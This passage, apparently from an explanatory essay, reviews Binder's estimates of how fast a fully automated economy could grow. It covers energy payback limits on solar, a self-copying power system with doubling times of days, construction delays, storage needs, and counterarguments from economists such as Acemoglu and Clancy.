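An industry can't grow faster than one divided by its payback time, so solar limits the whole economy's growth to 1 ÷ 1.57 = 0.64 per year. Once Binder includes every other industry, the growth rate is 0.48 per year with solar, compared with 1.15 with fossil fuels, so the economy doubles in about 17 months instead of 7. Both rates assume emergency hours and 2017 methods. They also leave out offices and other capital that exists only for human workers, and apparently construction delays, which is why 1.15 is higher than the 0.79 in the earlier table.

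Binder's estimates for solar vary between posts. At emergency hours, but with the offices still included, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these continuous rates for a grid that uses a single technology:

| Source of all electricity | Costs of 2023 | Projected costs of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar without batteries | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 |
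| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Removing the offices should have raised the solar rate, so the later figure of 0.48 evidently comes from a different way of modeling solar farms. The estimates still all give a doubling time of one to two years for an economy without fossil fuels.

Even if energy were free, Binder's rate of 1.15 would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

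### Energy payback as a limit

Energy payback also sets a limit that doesn't depend on prices. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. It needs ten days to produce as much energy as it cost, so if all its output goes into making more panels, the fleet grows by a tenth of its size per day. In general:

fastest growth rate = share of energy reinvested ÷ energy payback time

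shortest doubling time = ln 2 × energy payback time ÷ share of energy reinvested

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. If all their output went into building more solar farms, capacity could double in 0.69 years, or a little over eight months. Doubling in a year would take 69% of their output, leaving less than a third for all other uses.

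Actual solar growth is far below this limit. The panels installed in 2025 will generate roughly 620 TWh a year, so making them took about that much energy, or 2% of world electricity supply. Energy payback would become a serious constraint only if the world built enough solar to double its electricity supply within a year or two.

Better technology could relax the limit by making panels lighter, because much of a panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow about a billionfold (2³⁰) over the life of a machine that lasts thirty years. The machine would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of that time, so lighter equipment that wears out quickly would be a better investment.

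### A power system designed to copy itself

Binder takes this to an extreme with the plastic-film panels described earlier, which last one year. His complete system adds iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, and aluminum lines that carry the power 1,000 km. If making it took as much energy as it would with today's industrial processes, the system would need 10.4 days to generate that energy.

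The payback limit alone would then allow a doubling every week, but a real system would have two further costs. Producers have to spend energy before the panels start working, and while they wait the fleet could have been growing. With an average delay of *τ*, the growth rate *λ* and payback time *T* satisfy:

*λ* × *T* × e^(*λτ*) = 1

Factories also take energy to build. One of Binder's aluminum smelting cells would have to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it matched the energy used to build it. This hardly matters if the cell lasts for decades in a slow economy. But in an economy that doubles every 13 days, the average machine is only 19 days old, so each ton of aluminum has to carry a large share of the smelter's own energy cost. Adding up these costs for 36 industrial processes gives, with *λ* measured per day:

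10.4*λ* + 154*λ*² = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. The table shows how the limit for this 1,000 km system depends on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Materials and installation | 7 days |
| Materials, installation and production delays | 9 days |
| Materials, installation and factories | 13 days |
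| All of these, with delays in building the factories | 16 days |
| Factories with as much capital as today's, but no delays | 32 days |

The 16-day figure is an unreviewed calculation about equipment that nobody has deployed. An AI model, Claude, helped design the system and estimated the size and construction time of the factories. The battery's proposed catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. Even if everything worked, a system that started at the size of today's world supply would outgrow known iodine reserves within about eleven weeks.

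The calculation makes it fairly certain that a doubling time of a few weeks would not violate conservation of energy, even with factories much heavier than Binder's. But whether an economy could grow that fast also depends on vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminum wire. Binder acknowledges that these could be slower to produce, and that he can't estimate how much slower as easily from basic physics.

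Davidson and Hadshar, in a note for Forethought, also put the limit at days or weeks, but they base it on a comparison between robots and animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, though animals, unlike robots, don't need to build steelworks to reproduce.

### Construction delays and hidden bottlenecks

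Delays slow growth less than one might expect in an economy that has already rebuilt itself, because such an economy can start more projects at once. At emergency hours, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.48 even if an average of two years passes between spending on a building and its completion, provided equipment arrives within about five weeks. If builders spend evenly over a project, that average means construction takes four years.

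The first doubling is more sensitive to delays. In the transition model, with everything reinvested, a one-year average delay lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 5.6. A solar farm that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months, so Binder's preferred assumption fits today's solar farms once they have permits and equipment. It doesn't fit reactors, because one that takes 62 months to build has an average delay of 31 months, far longer than any in his transition tables.

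High-voltage lines take even longer, routinely seven to ten years or more, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Binder leaves permits and order queues out of the delays in his model. Leaving out queues is partly fair, because they form when there are too few factories, and the model already requires the economy to build more.

But the model can only show a shortage in an industry it treats separately. In the 71-industry version, machinery is a single product, so a factory that makes packaging machines can in effect switch to making gas turbines. The real bottlenecks for turbines are single-crystal blades and very large forgings, which are tiny parts of broad categories. Advanced chips could also be a bottleneck, and Binder accepts that a broad category could hide it. His first doubling is therefore more believable for solar, whose factories already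 have spare capacity, than for gas or nuclear power.

That creates a different problem, because the transition model assumes that each industry keeps its present methods, including today's mix of power plants. Nuclear reactors supply about 17% of American electricity, so keeping that share during a four-year doubling would mean opening about 20 GW of reactors in the first year. Most of that capacity would have to come from something faster to build, presumably solar, which needs more capital. The four-year estimate doesn't include the cost of that switch.

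### Storage and round-the-clock factories

The fastest growth rates depend on factories running day and night. A solar-powered economy would need a lot of storage to do this. Adding four-hour batteries lowers Binder's rate for solar from 0.68 to 0.45 at 2030 costs, and he acknowledges that four hours would not be enough for a reliable supply. More batteries would lower the rate further, unless they became much cheaper.

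Factories could instead work only while the sun shone. They would need about three times as many machines to make as much in eight hours as in twenty-four, so they would lose the advantage of running around the clock. Some industries could compromise by running cheap equipment that uses a lot of power at midday and expensive equipment all the time. A mixture of solar and fossil fuel would also help in the early years, but emissions would be higher.

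### Tasks that resist automation

Some work may remain human for a long time. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. The general rule is:

possible growth before workers run short = 1 ÷ share of tasks that need people

Growing twentyfold takes 4.3 doublings, so this limit wouldn't affect the first two. If one task in five needed people, production could grow only fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, which is still enough for the first two.

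The argument works well for tasks that most people can learn, but less well if the remaining jobs are inspecting reactor welds or certifying a new turbine blade, since a former office worker might need years of training. An economy could then run short of a particular skill almost immediately while millions of other workers were idle.

### Who would want the output

The planner in Binder's model does not need to find customers, but turbine makers do, and their doubts about future orders are an important reason for the present turbine shortage. A market economy would build as fast as the planner does only if investors were confident that someone would eventually pay for what the new factories made.

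The first few doublings of physical output would have plenty of uses. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or over three doublings. But if automation lowered wages and most of the income went to the owners of machines, demand from ordinary households could grow much more slowly than production unless governments redistributed some of that income.

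Governments might pay for continued growth. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition makes restraint hard to sustain, because a country that reinvests more can soon outproduce one that consumes more. The argument is plausible for military rivals, but an arms race could also divert materials from new power stations, as the Second World War did in the United States.

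### Dollars instead of kilowatt-hours

Binder's tables measure most flows in dollars, which can hide changes in physical quantities. In 2017, American industry paid about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and households paid about 13, so a dollar of industrial spending bought nearly twice as much electricity. If a boom favored heavy industry, electricity supply might have to grow faster in terawatt-hours than in dollars.

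The utilities category also includes gas and water distribution, so a doubling of utilities isn't exactly a doubling of electricity. These problems make precise figures such as 4.3 years doubtful, but they probably don't turn a doubling time of a few years into one of several decades. Binder's estimates for other rich countries are broadly similar, which suggests that his result doesn't depend on a quirk of the American data.

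### Economists who expect modest growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise American GDP by only about 1% over ten years. The method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. With a little under 5% of tasks and savings of roughly 15%, productivity rises by about 0.7%. Higher investment accounts for the rest of the GDP increase.

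Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. The two calculations hardly conflict, because Acemoglu estimates the effect of automating a few tasks and Binder assumes that machines can do everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. That forecast may be correct, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for or against it.

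They also measure different things. Binder calculates physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines made steel and electricity very cheap, output of both could grow rapidly while adding much less to GDP, and medical care and other human services could take up a growing share of spending. An economist could then correctly predict fairly modest GDP growth for a decade in which electricity supply quadrupled.

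In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, economist Matt Clancy raises a more general objection based on history. He says that earlier technologies transformed the economy without causing explosive growth, and that a sudden influx of intelligence did not drive the rapid catch-up of East Asian countries. He still gives explosive growth some chance, because growth has accelerated before. The theorists answer that electricity and computers always left some work for people, so growth still depended on the supply of workers. This is a good reason not to treat those cases as proof that explosive growth is impossible, but the theorists still have no historical example to support their own view.

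Standard growth theory supports these models more than most economists' forecasts do. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that basic models predict accelerating growth if AI fully automates labor and helps improve technology. More output then pays for more machines, AI workers and research, which raise output again. The review describes this as strong but not conclusive evidence, because growth may also depend on things the models leave out.

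One of these is regulation, which Binder expects to delay automation without stopping it, since robot factories could move to whichever state or country allowed them. xAI made a small move of this kind when it put turbines across the state line in Mississippi. But a high-voltage line or a copper mine can't move as easily, so local opposition could slow some parts of an automated economy much more than others.

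In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right, because the models begin after the hardest step, full automation. People still do most of the work even on solar farms, and Binder's four years would start only when machines could do all of it, along with every job in the mines and factories that supply the panels.
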